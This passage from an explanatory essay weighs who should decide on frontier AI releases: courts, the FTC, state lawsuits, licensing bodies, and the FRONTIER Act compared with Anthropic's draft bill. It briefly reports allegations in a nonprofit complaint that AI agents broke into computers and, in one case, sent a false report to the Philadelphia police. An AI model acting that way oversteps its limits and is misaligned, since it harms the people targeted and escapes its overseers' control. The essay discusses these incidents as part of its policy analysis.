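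The developer can also argue that the attacker chose to commit the crime, because courts hesitate to hold a supplier responsible for a customer's crime. They hesitate less when the supplier could have foreseen it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that only the kind of harm needs to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens. A developer that has tested a model's hacking skills would therefore find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack.

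Since 2005, Congress has protected gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, but it has given AI developers no equivalent protection. Courts have also not settled whether a model is a product, since much of its output is text and American law strongly protects speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

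Some lawyers favor strict liability, under which the hospital would not have to prove carelessness. Courts already apply it to blasting with explosives. Blycha and colleagues call its use for AI agents an open question, and warn that companies could not manage the liability without better insurance and better ways to trace what an agent did. The EU's revised rules on defective products will apply to software sold from 9 December 2026 and take reasonably foreseeable use into account. They compensate injured people, so a patient could claim but the hospital could not recover its business losses.

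### The 2026 lawsuits and the FTC inquiry

Consumer protection law fits intended harm less well, because the customer who wanted attack software received what they asked for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Lawyers could dispute whether the hospital's patients count as consumers of the model.

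The rule against deception is easier to apply. If a developer advertises safeguards it knows are weak, the FTC can challenge the advertisement without deciding who is to blame for an attack. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and that it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry can uncover evidence that voluntary testers never see, but it normally begins after something has gone wrong.

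In November two lawsuits tried to use state law in a similar way. On 12 November four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the groups allege five unlawful practices, including the development of superintelligence and of AI that improves itself.

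Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the companies' own warnings. It also describes AI agents that broke into computers or, in one case, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are better evidence of agents acting without permission than of people using models to cause harm, although the nonprofits also allege that the models help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe.

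The State of California does not face that obstacle in its own suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state accuses the company of endangering the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading people about safety. If the case goes to trial, a judge may have to decide which safeguards are adequate, which no US statute now specifies.

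### How the institutions compare

The table applies the five tests to the institutions as they stood in late 2026.

| Institution | Acts before release? | Sees the evidence? | Independent of the maker? | Can refuse? | Controls the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military approving a shell | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not of the buyer | Yes | Yes |
| AI developer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, by refusing requests and closing accounts |
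| US and British testers | If the developer agrees | What the developer shares | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Office | It receives reports but grants no license | Yes, on demand | Yes | Yes, usually after release | No |
| California and New York | Only by requiring disclosure | Published documents and incident reports | Yes | No | No |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | It could | No general right to it | Yes | Yes | Only by restricting who has access |
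| Police and criminal courts | No | After an investigation begins | Yes | No | Yes, if they find the user |
| Civil courts and the FTC | Rarely | Yes, through subpoenas | Yes | Yes, by court order | No |

Only the developer both reliably sees the evidence and can block a release, but it is also the only institution that is not independent. The others could make up for this if they shared information quickly, but no law puts them under a common authority. A tester who found a serious danger would have to hope that the company listened or that another part of the government had the power to act.

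### The bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to create such a power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first circulated a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Bullock thought it was the best federal proposal so far but opposed it as written, because it would have overridden too many state laws. He also thought it was unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate.

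Obernolte and Trahan then wrote the narrower FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Commerce official would license independent auditors. The largest developers would have to hire an auditor and give it access to their records at any time. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

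The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes in its definition of catastrophic risk a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if that help is not publicly available. The definition therefore covers human attackers, whom California's definition probably leaves out. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a model helped with 40 hospital attacks in a year and each killed two patients, 80 people would die without any one attack reaching the threshold.

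The auditor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles a commander's judgment on proportionality, except that a private organization would make it about a product with millions of uses. Auditors must prove their independence from the AI industry to get a license, but even an independent auditor will find it hard to compare faster medical research with a small chance of an epidemic.

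Anthropic has circulated a competing draft, which Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains the differences that angered safety advocates:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce secretary | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| When a judge is involved | Afterward, if the developer objects | Beforehand |
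| Who checks the developer | Auditors with a federal license | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier safety | Overrides new duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides some laws on the same subjects |

The difference over courts determines whether a model can stay available during a dispute. Suppose a flaw in a model gives ten criminals a day working attack software, and a judge needs two weeks to hear both sides. Under Anthropic's draft, 140 criminals could obtain the software before the ruling. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce switch the model off at once, but if Commerce was wrong, every legitimate user would have lost two weeks of access unnecessarily.

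Judges can issue temporary orders within a day in an emergency, so the practical gap may be smaller. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order from the secretary would also expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. These limits would address much of what went wrong in June, when Anthropic received an order with no specific reasons and no end date.

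Still, a company that had just been through that order would understandably want a judge involved first. In its June statement, Anthropic supported government power to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's June proposal, under which the government could block or reverse releases that fail their tests, to aviation regulation. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its October draft represents its June proposals. But under the draft, officials would have to ask a court to use this power, which makes it weaker than an aviation regulator's.

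Letting evaluators certify themselves is harder to defend. According to Stanciuc, Bullock said that without licenses, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic has agreed to rewrite only the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Unpassed bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Swenson writes that the Democrats, who won control in November, stress the need to regulate AI, so similar proposals are likely to return.

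### Who should decide

People who want to leave the decision to developers can point to Mythos Preview. Anthropic understood the model's abilities before anyone else did, and it withheld the model from public sale though no government had ordered it to. A regulator would have needed weeks to learn what the company already knew. President Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves, according to Swenson.

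The public benefits from a developer's restraint only if every leading company makes the same choice, because otherwise a rival can sell a similar model to the customers the developer turned away. Anthropic, the best example of such restraint, accepts that government should be able to block some releases, so it does not argue that voluntary restraint is enough.

**A licensing body**, a public authority that approves models before release, could pass all five tests except control of the user. Governments already approve medicines and aircraft this way, and a company cannot avoid the rules by being less careful than its competitors. The idea once had industry support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly favored licenses for powerful models in 2023.

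The June order illustrates two risks of a power to refuse. An official may act on weak evidence, or may punish a company the administration dislikes. Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic after their earlier dispute over military use. Anthropic also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. A statute could address both risks by fixing the standard in advance and requiring published reasons. It could not supply the expert staff, and Bullock doubts that the present Commerce secretary would make the work a priority.

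A license would also approve the model in general, before anyone knew what a particular user would ask. The licensing body could judge how well the safeguards work, but it would have to leave decisions about individual requests to the developer.

Courts rule after the harm has happened, so they do not have to predict it. They hear both sides, can force a company to hand over internal documents, and can distinguish a developer that ignored warnings from one that took every reasonable precaution. The prospect of paying damages also encourages developers to be careful in situations that no legislator foresaw.

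This works reasonably well for an attack on one hospital but badly for a catastrophe, because compensation does not help the dead and the company may be unable to pay. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might not cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that would go bankrupt from a $50 billion loss has no further financial reason to prevent a $500 billion loss.

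**Users.** If users alone were responsible, the law would punish only the person who chose to do harm. Security testers, chemists and novelists would not have to convince a chatbot that their requests are legitimate, and no company or official would decide which questions adults may ask. Most of the law on ordinary tools already follows this principle.

Holding users responsible prevents harm only if they can be found and the threat of punishment is enough to deter them. Armies can identify and imprison their own soldiers, but they still lock up their ammunition because punishing a soldier after an explosion does not undo the damage. An attacker in another country may have little fear of prosecution. The developer could require users to prove who they are before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with the partners who received Mythos 5. This would make the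 threat of punishment more credible, but the developer would again be deciding whom to trust.
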